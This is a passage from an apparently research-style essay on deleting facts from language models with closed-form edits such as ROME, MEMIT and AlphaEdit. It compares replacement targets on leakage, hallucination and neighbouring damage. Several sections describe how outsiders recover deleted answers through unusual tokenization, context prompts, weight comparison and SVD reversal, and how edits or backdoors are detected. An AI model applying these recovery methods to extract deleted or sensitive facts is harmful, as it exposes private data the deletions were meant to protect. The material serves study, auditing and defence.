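If this account is right, the choice of target can have only a limited effect on whether the answer can be recovered, because no v* can remove a copy of the fact stored in other layers. But a maximum-entropy target may mask that copy at more layers than "dummy" does.

The experiment does not establish this for every target, because every edit wrote a false object. A refusal or a dummy would probably behave similarly, since the search for v* raises the probability of a chosen string in the same way. Fact erasure and maximum entropy don't raise the probability of any particular string, so they may not produce the same strong signal, and a mask trained on false answers might fail to reverse them. Holmov and colleagues leave AlphaEdit for future work. Training the mask required the original model and thousands of known answers, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits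 in LLMs* (2025) restored original outputs from the edited weights alone.

Researchers have also recovered old answers without changing any weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave that answer again in 73 per cent of AlphaEdit cases, though the test set contained only facts already known to be vulnerable. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) split the same question into tokens in unusual ways, and 38.6 per cent of these splits produced the old answer despite the edit or unlearning.

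The Wikipedia test shows that a suppressed answer can resurface, but the test would not help an attacker who doesn't know the answer, because the summary already reveals it. The tokenization result is more worrying for deletion because the question stays the same and contains no hint of the answer.

### Evidence from models trained to refuse

Results from gradient training are more favourable to refusals. A 2026 test used six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that different training methods had made worse at multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 73 per cent correctly. Further training on unrelated mathematics problems raised the refusal-trained version's accuracy by 5 points, from 35 to 40 per cent. The other five versions gained between 17 and 41 points.

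This is the opposite of the result on GPT-J, where "I don't know" leaked more than "dummy". But the refusal-trained model had also lost much of its general knowledge. It scored 47 per cent on a broad test, compared with 63 per cent for the version that regained the most, and its score fell further during the mathematics training. A damaged model may recover less because it works less well. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also overstates recovery. In a related test on two of the other versions, only 40 to 47 per cent of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported the correct choice.

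Refusals do not always prevent recovery either. A separate red-teaming test recovered knowledge from a model changed with LUNAR, Shen and colleagues' refusal-state method, by shifting the model's internal activations back. The training method and the extent of the change to the weights may therefore affect recovery more than the refusal itself does.

### An experiment that could settle the question

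A decisive experiment would delete the same facts from the same chat model with every target, using ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Researchers would adjust each edit until the old answer had the same low probability on the original prompt. They would also vary the strength of the edits and compare targets when the edits did equal damage to other facts, so that a target could not score better just because its edits damaged the model more.

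To test whether a deleted answer can still be recovered, researchers would need to measure how often the model guesses it by luck. They could teach one copy of the model some invented facts, delete them, and compare that copy with another that never learned them. The experiment should also include facts from pretraining, because editing methods can behave differently on fine-tuned facts.

The other control would separate refusing from forgetting. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, uses two controls of this kind. One tells the model to answer "I don't know", and the other pushes its internal state in a refusal direction. Neither changes the weights, so the model still has all its knowledge. If a refusal edit leaks as much as these controls do, it has changed what the model says without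 removing any knowledge.

The researchers would then run every test on every edit: reading intermediate layers, rephrasing, unusual tokenization, a mask trained separately for each target, and retraining on related facts, as Deeb and Roger did. If the differences between targets disappear at equal strength, a developer can choose a target based on its effect on users and on neighbouring facts. If the deleted answer still leaks 1.5 times as much with "I don't know" as with "dummy", as it did in GPT-J, then using a refusal means accepting a greater risk that the answer can be recovered.

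## What the model says in place of the deleted fact

A model still responds when a user asks about a deleted fact. The response most likely to mislead the user is a hallucination, which here means a fluent, specific and false answer in place of the deleted fact. For example, a model that used to give a man's citizenship as Norwegian and now gives it as Danish is hallucinating. "Dummy" isn't a hallucination, because nobody would take it for an answer, and neither is "I don't know", because it makes no specific claim. If the model answered correctly before the edit, the edit induced the hallucination.

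Many deletion experiments score an answer by its overlap with the true one, which can't identify hallucinations. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, applied several unlearning methods, all based on gradient training, and asked each resulting model where an invented author came from. The true answer was "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium." One model gave the same sentence with London, England as the birthplace. This answer keeps five of the true answer's seven words, so its word recall is 0.71 and the model appears to have retained most of the fact. The score also can't distinguish a stray word from a polite refusal, since both would get about zero.

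### What each target produces

With a false-answer target, hallucination is the intended result, so the better the edit works, the more often it misleads people.

A dummy target should produce visible nonsense or an empty reply, but an edit that falls short of its target can produce something else. Wang and colleagues give sample answers from GPT-2 XL after deleting facts with MEMIT, using an end-of-text target, and with LAW, their method for displacing old values:

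| What the prompt asks for | True answer | After MEMIT | After LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional universe | The DC Universe | End-of-text token | "None" |
| A person's citizenship | Norway | "Norway" | "Denmark" |
| The language a person speaks and writes | Portuguese | "English" | "iban chat" |

MEMIT's "English" is a hallucination that nobody chose as a target. The edit may have left enough of the old value to favour languages in general but too little to favour Portuguese. LAW's answers are a null reply, a hallucination and nonsense, roughly as expected from an edit that moves a value without a specified target. Wang and colleagues selected these examples, so the rate of each outcome can't be estimated from them.

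Fact erasure should cause more hallucinations than LAW, because it tends to promote the model's second choice, which is usually a plausible object of the same kind.

The user sees only the words a model outputs, so a maximum-entropy target may not come across as ignorance. Many systems output the most probable token at each step. If "Lyon" has a probability of 0.2 per cent and every other token has less, such a system prints "Lyon" just as it would at 80 per cent. A system that samples at random from a perfectly flat distribution would almost always print an irrelevant fragment. Real edits fall between these cases, so the same edited model could produce a hallucination under one setting and gibberish under another.

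*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) uses gradient training to make a model rate all the options in multiple-choice questions about a person as equally probable. The paper argues that adding distracting facts, by contrast, leaves the true fact in place and is unlikely to lead to a refusal. This argument is a reason to doubt that a false-answer edit will make a model admit ignorance.

Chat models can respond to a removal in yet another way. Suslik and colleagues erased Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B by editing its weights, without naming a replacement, and then asked who the main character in Harry Potter was. The model replied "Please provide me with the context!" This is neither a false answer nor an admission of ignorance, and a user would probably take it for a misunderstanding. (Their edits remove whole concepts, so a ROME-style edit to one fact may behave differently.)

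Only a refusal target is meant to give the user a sensible reply, but the edit doesn't always produce one. After Li and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write refusals into Llama2-7B, the model stopped giving a deleted answer but produced strange tokens such as "times" instead. Their overlap scores also showed that rephrasing the question can bring back part of the true answer.

### Hallucination rates after gradient training

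Tan and colleagues measured hallucination directly, though not for closed-form edits. They trained small added modules that reduce the model's attention to the words that carry a fact. GPT-4 then compared each answer with the original and marked whether it was coherent but false, and whether it revealed the deleted content. On the original questions, both rates were zero. Asked about Desmet's birthplace, the model replied "Nobody knows", which is implausible for an author but doesn't name a false birthplace. On rephrased questions, 7 per cent of the answers were hallucinations, so a refusal that fails on a new wording can lead to an invented answer, not just a leak of the deleted fact.

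The hallucination rate depended heavily on how much attention the training removed:

| Attention removed from important words | Fall in overlap with true answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 62% |
| 40% | 73% | 59% |
| 60% | 87% | 61% |
| 80% | 90% | 48% |
| 99% | 99% | 0% |

At 80 per cent, the model had apparently forgotten nearly everything, but almost half of its answers were hallucinations. Closed-form edits that write only part of the residual might also cause hallucinations. This is only a guess, because those edits change an MLP layer's output and leave the attention weights unchanged.

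### Who should prevent hallucination

Wang and colleagues argue that the edit only needs to remove what the model learned in pretraining, and that later instruction tuning can teach it to say "I don't know" when it lacks knowledge. They base this argument on earlier work that found that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining. They accept that after the edit, a fluent model may complete "ChatGPT is developed by" with the name of another company.

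Deletion requests usually arrive after instruction tuning has finished, so a developer would have to tune the model again after each batch of deletions, and the extra training could disturb the edited weights. The tuning would also have to make the model refuse because the knowledge is missing, rather than attach a stock phrase to certain questions. Most of the refusals that Gu and colleagues trained into an already unlearned model failed after a follow-up question. This suggests that tuning a model to refuse after a deletion may not work well, although their model had lost its knowledge through gradient training, not a closed-form edit.

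Li and colleagues say the edit itself must produce a trustworthy refusal instead of random tokens or misleading phrases. They take this standard from Shen and colleagues, who call it controllability. It requires that, after a deletion, the model say it can't answer, in a coherent reply that fits the question. If the edit meets this standard, a developer can release the edited weights without further training.

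### How people rated the refusals

To test whether edits meet this standard, Li and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 32, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants first marked whether each answer showed that the model had forgotten the fact. If it did, they rated it from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and for "semantic entailment", meaning how well it relates to the question. "Sorry, I don't have information about Harry Potter's author" should therefore score higher on semantic entailment than a bare "I don't know".

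Tailored refusals, which the model writes for each question before the edit, made both AlphaEdit's and WISE's answers more relevant, and AlphaEdit's more trustworthy. The answers from WISE, which isn't a closed-form method, became slightly less trustworthy but still ranked first. Li and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" that comes with more relevant answers. It may also be partly due to a change in which answers were rated. The ratings cover only answers where the model forgot the fact, and WISE presumably forgot fewer facts with tailored refusals, since the overlap between its answers and the true ones rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

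Among the gradient-training methods, participants preferred DPO, which trains the model to say "I don't know", over gradient difference, which doesn't. In one example, the model trained with gradient difference failed to forget the fact and also went off topic, mentioning an author's birthplace.

These ratings support tailoring for AlphaEdit, but they don't show which target is best. Every edit in the study aimed for a refusal, so nobody rated a dummy word or a flattened distribution. The trustworthiness score also combines false facts, offensive statements and low-quality text, so a stray "times" and a wrong name stated confidently could get the same low rating.

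### What a model that never learned the fact would say

Li and colleagues justify refusals partly by saying that an edited model should behave as if it had never seen the fact. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning by this comparison. Unlearning succeeds when the changed model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. They treat refusals, knowledge edits and high-entropy outputs as different goals, because none of these guarantees a match with the retrained model. They add that a retrained model may still give partly correct or reasonable answers. A blanket refusal can therefore bring the overlap score close to zero, which appears perfect, while making the changed model less like the retrained one.

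*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* gives figures for such a comparison. Its reference is a version of Llama-2-7B that learned about 90 per cent of TOFU's invented authors and never saw the rest. On questions about the missing authors, the scores were:

| Model | Overlap with true answers | Probability of true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the facts | 0.41 | 0.15 |
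| ROME with "dummy" | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| IKE with an incorrect answer | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Gradient training towards "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The model trained to answer "I don't know" differs from the reference on both measures. It avoids the true answers but still assigns them high probability, as one would expect if training had suppressed the facts without removing them. IKE, which doesn't change the weights, matches the reference almost exactly on overlap, partly because its false answers follow the same sentence pattern as the true ones. ROME with "dummy" passed the paper's statistical test of resemblance to the reference, even though a model never trained on the facts wouldn't answer "dummy".

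A little arithmetic shows when a refusal is the most faithful single output. Suppose the retrained model gives output b with probability q(b), counting all refusals as one output. An edited model that always gives b then differs from it by

distance = 1 − q(b)

This is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of outputs. If the retrained model refuses 10 per cent of the time and outputs "Lyon" 30 per cent of the time, an edit that always refuses is at a distance of 0.9, and one that always outputs "Lyon" is at 0.7. An edit that always outputs "Dummy" is at 1, because the retrained model never does. Among edits that always give the same output, refusal is closest only if the retrained model refuses more often than it gives any one answer. The retrained model might also sometimes output "Paris", the deleted answer, and an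 edit that matched it exactly would then do the same.

Tan and colleagues reject the retrained model as the standard where hallucination matters, and prefer a refusal, a minimal reply or even silence. In their comparison, the method that most resembled a retrained model changed Desmet's birthplace to London. It scored 0.89 for resemblance, while their own method scored 0.17. For a chat product, users seem better off with an admission of ignorance than with the kind of guess a retrained model would make. But the developer should then defend the refusal as better behaviour, and can't use it as evidence that the training data no longer has any influence.

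Retraining a model without a fact it learned in pretraining costs too much, so nobody knows how often that reference model would refuse to answer. Asking about invented subjects is an imperfect substitute, because a model that knows the Eiffel Tower's height and architect might well guess its city, even if it would refuse to discuss a tower that doesn't exist.

Even a clean deletion doesn't determine what the model says instead. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, studied a small model that looks up facts in an external database instead of storing them in its weights. After they deleted facts from the database and switched it off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11 per cent of 12,228 tests. With the database on, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States led the model to answer "New York City", which it took from the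 entry for the largest city. The system was set to return the nearest entry even when nothing matched well, whereas a stricter setting returns "unknown" if no entry is close enough.

### Base models and chat models

Part of the disagreement between Wang and Li comes from the models they used. Wang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are base models with no chat training. Almost every natural continuation of "James Gobbo resides in" is a place. A base model that had never learned where he lived would also name one, so a false answer matches its behavior better than a refusal does. The form of the prompt also matters. LAW's "None" answered a question, where it makes sense, while "Denmark" completed a sentence that needed a country.

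Li and colleagues worked with instruction-tuned models. Users ask these models questions and expect to rely on the replies, and the models can decline to answer. The same invented residence therefore does more harm, and the case for a refusal is much stronger.

### The missing measurement

Existing tests mostly measure whether editing corrects hallucinations. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), for example, collects more than 6,000 false answers that models already give, in nine domains, and checks whether edits correct them. Deletion needs the reverse test, in which researchers would start with facts that a chat model gets right, use ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit to delete them with each target, and count how many answers become specific and false.

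After Suslik and colleagues' strongest combination of edits, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 6.7 per cent of open-ended questions about the erased concepts correctly, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the other responses were refusals and how many were made-up answers. To count them, a judge would have to sort every response into true, false, refusal or nonsense, for the original question, for rewordings and for a follow-up that presses the model to answer. If the deleted facts were invented and taught in fine-tuning, researchers could also question a copy of the model that never learned those facts, which would show how much of the guessing comes from ignorance and how much the edit adds.

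## Whether an outsider can tell that a fact was deleted

A deletion can remove an answer and still reveal that something was deleted. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a clinical assistant whose developer has suppressed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses that one, the refusal reveals the link. An attacker who can detect a deletion also knows which answer to try to recover. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, add that a detectable deletion can expose sensitive training data and the developer's internal policies.

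Other people want deletions to be detectable. A regulator may need to check that a developer carried out a deletion, or that an update labelled as a correction doesn't insert a backdoor. Sun and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider making "edit auditability" a standard compliance requirement. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025) adds that users could learn whether an answer comes from pretraining or a later edit, and that developers could trace an error to bad training data or an unauthorised change.

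How much an outsider can learn depends mostly on access. Someone who uses a chat service usually sees only text, someone who downloads a model can inspect its weights, and someone who kept an earlier version can compare the two versions.

### Reading only the model's answers

If a model names the birthplaces of 99 authors but answers "I don't know" or "dummy" for the hundredth, anyone who asks about all 100 will easily notice the exception. A false birthplace looks like the other 99 answers unless the reader knows the true one. Nearly every reader knows a famous fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but they may still think a false answer is an ordinary error.

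Au and colleagues tested how much refusals reveal about deletions. They made models forget some facts about one author, or about one pair of companies, and kept other facts about the same names. Then they searched for the forgotten questions, using only the model's text output and a set of questions that the deletion hadn't affected. With three models and three training methods, they identified the right name or pair in every run, from lists of 24 to 223 candidate names. Depending on the data set, they also recovered 86 to 95 per cent of the forgotten questions, although 32 to 42 per cent of the questions they flagged were false alarms. For TOFU's invented authors, this took at most 5,000 queries, compared with about 800,000 for trying every combination.

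Besides DPO and LUNAR, they tried NPO, which trains the model away from its original answers. The three methods left different traces.

| Method | Forgotten questions recovered | Flagged questions that were correct | Overlap with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97% | 59% | 0.23 |
| NPO | 94% | 53% | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% | 0.12 |

NPO suppressed the answers best, yet nearly all of its forgotten questions were recoverable. Testing whether an answer is gone is therefore a poor way to tell whether the deletion is hidden. LUNAR hid more of the questions. Au and colleagues note that it makes a model refuse questions about the forgotten name much as it refuses questions about any unknown name, which probably explains the difference.

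They also found that after one contract between two companies was deleted from a model, the model tended to refuse questions about the first company's other contracts too. Because these refusals looked the same as the refusal for the deleted contract, even asking every possible question identified the right pair of companies in only 89 per cent of runs.

Au and colleagues didn't test closed-form edits, but a refusal written by ROME could well have a similar pattern. A subject's key hardly changes between questions, so the refusal may appear on several questions about that subject. An outsider would then find the subject easily but have more trouble telling which fact the developer meant to delete.

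Detection was much less successful with models that don't refuse. *FUMA*, a version of Deepak and colleagues' paper, describes models that had each forgotten one question and its answer through gradient difference, a training method that doesn't specify a replacement. GPT-4 read five questions with the model's answers and had to pick the forgotten one. It was right 22.5 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, because the answers were still plausible. Measuring how well the model predicted the text raised the best result only to 22.7 per cent. This experiment isn't directly comparable with Au and colleagues', since GPT-4 saw one answer per question and they made hundreds or thousands of queries. But the difference in results is what one would expect if outsiders mainly notice the form of the replacement.

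A persistent questioner may still be able to recover the original answer from a model edited to give a false one. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, learned prompts that steer an edited model back towards its earlier answers without changing its weights. If a model normally answers "Rome" but answers "Paris" with such a prompt, the questioner has reason to suspect an edit. This isn't proof, because the same technique also improved factual recall in unedited models, by 54 per cent in relative terms.

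An outsider may also want to know whether a developer has made a model forget anything at all. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to distinguish original models from unlearned ones. They report over 90 per cent accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, with larger models easier to detect. On such prompts, they found a clearer signal in the model's internal activations than in its text. But the methods they tested remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge. A single closed-form edit changes far less and is meant not to affect unrelated text, so I don't expect it to leave such a broad trace.

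### Inspecting the edited model

*Has this Fact been Edited?* calls the detection problem DEED, short for detecting knowledge edits. The task is to decide whether a particular fact in an edited model comes from pretraining or from an edit. The researchers attempted 1,000 edits with each editor and kept only those that also worked on a reworded prompt. They then trained a simple classifier on 126 examples, half of them edited, using the model's last hidden state and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities as input.

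The classifier works because edited answers have unusually high probabilities. The search for v* keeps raising the probability of the new answer, while pretraining leaves many true facts with much lower probabilities. The classifier's scores below are F1, which combines the share of edits it finds with the share of flagged facts that were edits. In an unedited model, it scored between 46 and 51.

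| Model and editor | zsRE | CounterFact | zsRE, probabilities only | CounterFact, probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 75.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.6 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 74.2 | 74.5 | 67.5 | 76.2 |

The classifier does almost as well with the probabilities alone as with both inputs. A chat service that shows token probabilities may therefore reveal nearly as much as the weights would. The classifier also doesn't need to be trained on edits to the model being tested. One trained on edits to GPT-2 XL scored 95 on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version of GPT-2 XL. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a similar classifier can detect ROME and MEMIT edits.

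These scores would look worse in a search through a whole model. The test sets seem to have held about as many edited facts as unedited ones, since a classifier given no useful information was right about half the time. If so, the published figures for ROME edits to GPT-J on CounterFact imply that the classifier catches 90 per cent of edits and wrongly flags about 9 per cent of other facts. If one fact in 1,000 is an edit, only about 1 per cent of the flagged facts would be real edits. The method is therefore good for checking a fact that someone already suspects was edited, but poor for searching a model for unknown edits.

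*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* removes the need for a list of suspect facts. The researchers made hundreds of copies of a model, each with one edited fact. They then trained other weights in the edited layer until the model responded to a fixed, meaningless input with whatever object the edit had written. For ROME and its revised version, r-ROME, this recovered the written object in 88 to 99 per cent of new edits. Accuracy stayed above 85 per cent when the new edits involved relations absent from the training examples.

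The same paper reverses edits without knowing what they were. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which a singular value decomposition lists in order of size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + ...

Here W′ is the edited matrix, and σ₁ is the largest of the sizes. A ROME edit adds one rank-one piece. In GPT-2 XL this addition is so large that it nearly coincides with the largest piece of W′, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B it spreads over several of the largest pieces. Dropping the largest pieces removes most of the edit, and the model often gives the original answer using what remains of the matrix.

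| Model | Written object recovered (ROME) | Original output restored (ROME) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% |

The restoration figures measure how often the next token matched the unedited model's. They come from dropping the best number of pieces, between 10 and 15, which an outsider would have to guess. They still conflict with the view in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* that edits to weights are difficult to undo without the original model.

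How well an outsider can recover the written object depends heavily on the editor. For MEMIT, accuracy was 91 per cent on Qwen2.5 but 66 per cent on Mistral 7B. For AlphaEdit, it was below 3 per cent on both models tested, which the researchers attribute to AlphaEdit making the new object less prominent in the weights. AlphaEdit was much less effective at preventing recovery of the original outputs. After a batch of 1,000 edits, reversal restored 81 per cent of them in GPT-2 XL and 63 per cent in Llama 3 8B, but only after dropping 550 and 1,065 pieces respectively.

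Dropping pieces can also indicate whether a matrix contains an edit at all. The researchers gave models 100 unrelated passages from Wikipedia and dropped between 0 and 15 pieces. An edited GPT-J produced 2.46 different continuations per passage on average, and an unedited one 1.37. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 1.84 and 1.36. (Holmov and colleagues' single mask for many different edits also points to a common mark that a detector could use.)

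Reversing a deletion is worse than detecting it, because reversal restores the deleted answer. The outsider still has to know which question to ask. Reversing all the edits in the matrix at once also undoes any that the outsider would like to keep.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, address that last problem. They shrink individual entries within the largest pieces, choosing those that affect the selected edits but have little effect on others. They need only the edited model and a list of the edits to reverse, which a detector such as DEED would have to supply. In one test on GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, the model kept 74 per cent of its other edited answers, compared with 21 per cent when they removed the largest pieces entirely. They find that edits can be separated this way when there aren't too many of them. An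 auditor could use the method to remove a malicious edit and leave legitimate deletions in place, but an attacker could also use it to restore one deleted fact in a model that otherwise behaves much as its developer released it.

Trained unlearning can be just as visible in the weights. Deepak and colleagues used the weights to identify the forgotten question up to 99 per cent of the time. However, their best technique relied on small added modules that carried the unlearning, and a closed-form edit adds no modules. When they ignored the modules, they picked the right question from five candidates 35 to 41 per cent of the time.

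### Comparing the weights before and after

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall old copies. If a later version contains a deletion, anyone who kept the earlier one can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed. The earlier version also still contains the deleted fact. Sun and colleagues point out that finding one sensitive fact among billions of parameters normally takes too much work, but that the edit shows an attacker where to look.

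The reason lies in the update formula. MEMIT's weight change can be rearranged into

ΔW = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

where K holds the keys of the edited subjects, R holds the residuals and C summarises ordinary text. Multiplying by C gives

ΔW C = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ Kᵀ

Everything to the left of Kᵀ only supplies coefficients, so each row of ΔW C is a weighted sum of the edited subjects' keys. After a single ROME edit, every row is a multiple of one key. The rank of the weight change normally equals the number of edited facts, so an outsider can also count them. Anyone can estimate C from public text, and 100 samples were enough. AlphaEdit's projection removes part of each key, but the remaining part still identifies the subject.

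Because keys hardly depend on the wording of the question, an outsider can check which names on a list fit the pattern. Sun and colleagues edited 100 CounterFact subjects in Llama3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT or AlphaEdit and recovered 99 per cent of them from 2,000 candidates. For single ROME edits, they found the subject every time in all three models tested. Recall fell by no more than 3 per cent when the candidate list grew to ten million names. Without using the weights, they compared the models' token probabilities before and after the same 100 edits and found 68 per cent of the subjects after MEMIT and 45 per cent after AlphaEdit.

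The keys don't identify which fact about the subject changed. To find it, Sun and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. An ordinary edit leaves the model with very little uncertainty about its new answer, so they looked for the question on which entropy had fallen most, relative to the entropy remaining after the edit. With 100 MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, the right question ranked first among 1,000 candidates in 51 per cent of CounterFact cases and in the top 20 in 94 per cent. Putting the most likely questions to the unedited model then recovered 32 per cent of the original answers with one candidate each and 74 per cent with 20. On zsRE, this recovered only 7 per cent with one candidate and 42 per cent with 20.

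In one of the failures, Sun and colleagues edited where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, and the model also became more certain about where the band was headquartered and where it was developed, as if it were a company. The question they had actually edited ranked only 17th. An edit that affects many questions about a subject therefore hides which one was targeted, but it also damages the answers to the others.

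### Hiding the subject among decoys

Sun and colleagues propose a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated subjects into the update. The single-fact version is easiest to follow. Let d be a decoy key, scaled to the same length as the true key k, and let k̃ = k + αd, where α sets the strength of the disguise. The new update is

ΔW = r k̃ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying this by k still gives the full residual r, so the edit has the same effect as before at the true key. But the rows now point towards k̃, a mixture of the true subject and the decoys. Sun and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the structure of the weight change alone whether a developer has used this defence.

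They measured its strength by the average rank of the true subjects in the attacker's list of 2,000. With 100 edits, a perfect attack gives an average of 50.5 and random guessing about 1,000. At α = 5, the average for MEMIT on CounterFact rose from 51 to 394, and the edits succeeded as often as before, but the true subjects still ranked far higher than they would by chance. At α = 7, the average was 634, and AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46 per cent. For single ROME edits, even α = 9 moved the subject only from first place to about 17th on CounterFact and 30th on zsRE.

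The disguise also harms the decoys, which are real subjects. It works by making the update resemble their keys, so each decoy receives a larger share of the residual than an ordinary neighbour would. Sun and colleagues found that the model hallucinated more about decoy subjects once α reached 3. The effect on a decoy should depend on the replacement target. A refusal might make the model refuse questions about an unrelated person, and a false answer might make it state the wrong birthplace for that person.

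A replacement that hides the deletion from attackers also hides it from auditors, so a developer who uses one would have to give auditors a separate record of the edits.

### How the replacement target changes what outsiders learn

The detection studies on closed-form edits all tested edits that wrote ordinary objects, such as cities, languages and employers. None tested a refusal, a dummy or a flat distribution, so the rest of this comparison is inferred from the formulas.

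Comparing the old and new weights reveals a trace of the subject whatever target is chosen, because the trace comes from the keys and the target affects only the residual.

The target affects the search for the relation. Suppose the entropy of the model's answer is 1.5 bits before the edit. A dummy that the model gives with near certainty might reduce it to 0.1 bits, and a short refusal or a false answer should have much the same effect. A perfect maximum-entropy target would raise it to 15.6 bits, the value for 50,000 equally likely tokens. Sun and colleagues' score would then be negative, and the true question would fall towards the bottom of the list. Some of their ordinary edits also left the model less certain, and the true question then ranked in roughly the last 300 of 1,000. But this would protect the relation only until the attacker looked for large entropy changes in either direction.

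DEED would probably run into the same reversal. It should flag a dummy or a stock refusal as it does a false answer, because each has an unusually high probability. A flat distribution would escape a classifier trained on overconfident answers, though one trained on flat distributions might detect it just as easily. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* defines unlearning as leaving the model about as uncertain as one that never saw the fact, which suggests the standard an inconspicuous edit would need to meet. A dummy leaves the model too certain, and a flat distribution leaves it too uncertain, since even a model that never saw a person's birthplace would give places a higher probability than other words.

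The content of the written object determines what an outsider learns by recovering it. "Dummy" reveals that somebody deleted a fact, but nothing about the fact itself. "Rome" reveals that the fact concerned a place and rules out one candidate, but it doesn't reveal a deletion, because it could equally be a correction or planted misinformation. A stock refusal reveals as little as a dummy. A tailored refusal could be the worst choice. Li and colleagues' example mentions both Harry Potter and the author's name, so recovering that sentence would reveal the subject and the question. It is unknown whether anyone can recover a whole sentence from the weights, since the tracing experiments used short objects.

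Whether an edit can be reversed may depend more on how far the target moves the value than on what the target means. Removing the largest components of the edited matrix reverses ROME edits because the edit is large compared with the rest of the matrix. A target that needs a shorter residual should make the edit harder to find and remove this way, but it also leaves more of the old answer in place.

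Researchers comparing leakage across targets could also test these predictions by running all of these detectors on the same edited models. They would have to retrain the classifiers for each target, because a detector trained only on confident false answers may miss a flat distribution simply because it is unfamiliar. They would also need to count false alarms on questions that the unedited model already refuses or gets wrong. A refusal stands out only if the model rarely refuses similar questions, and nobody has measured how often that is true for the kinds of facts people ask developers to delete.

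## Damage to neighbouring facts and to the rest of the model

An edit that deletes one fact usually changes others too. Patil and colleagues measured this for single deletions. After each edit, they asked the model about 100 random facts from the same data set and about neighbouring facts, which had the same relation and object as the deleted fact. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the true object.

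The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the neighbouring facts lost on CounterFact.

| Target | GPT-J, ROME | GPT-J, MEMIT | GPT-2 XL, ROME | GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | Llama-2 7B, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 3.2 | – | – | – | – |
| "Dummy" | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 17.1 |
| Head projection | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
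| Fact erasure | 8.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| False answer | 9.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 15.5 |

"Dummy" did the least damage in every column except the first, where "I don't know" did about half a point less. The ranking of the other targets varied. False answers were the worst choice for ROME on GPT-J, but with MEMIT they did less damage than every target except "dummy". On Llama-2, a single deletion lowered scores on neighbouring facts by at least 15 points, whichever target was used. Scores on random facts fell much less, by at most 1 point on GPT-J and about 3 on Llama-2.

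### Whether less leakage costs more damage

For ROME on GPT-J, three of the targets suggest a trade-off between leakage and damage to neighbouring facts. Patil and colleagues recovered fewer deleted answers from the top-ranked tokens with "dummy" than with "I don't know", and fewer still with fact erasure, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell further at each step. Maximum entropy doesn't fit this pattern, because it leaked less than fact erasure and also did less damage. False answers did badly on both measures. The trade-off isn't a general rule, because on GPT-2 XL, ROME with "dummy" leaked less than ROME with fact erasure and did half the damage.

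Where damage does appear, it may depend more on the strength of the edit than on the target. Patil and colleagues kept the target the same but made their fact-erasure edits with added paraphrases more aggressive. On GPT-J, the loss on neighbouring facts rose from 6.2 to 27.8 points, and the loss on random facts from 0.7 to 4.7. Some of the mildest results in the table also come from weak edits. With MEMIT and the target "dummy", GPT-J lost only a point on neighbouring facts, but MEMIT also gave the new word less probability than ROME did.

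### The length and direction of the residual

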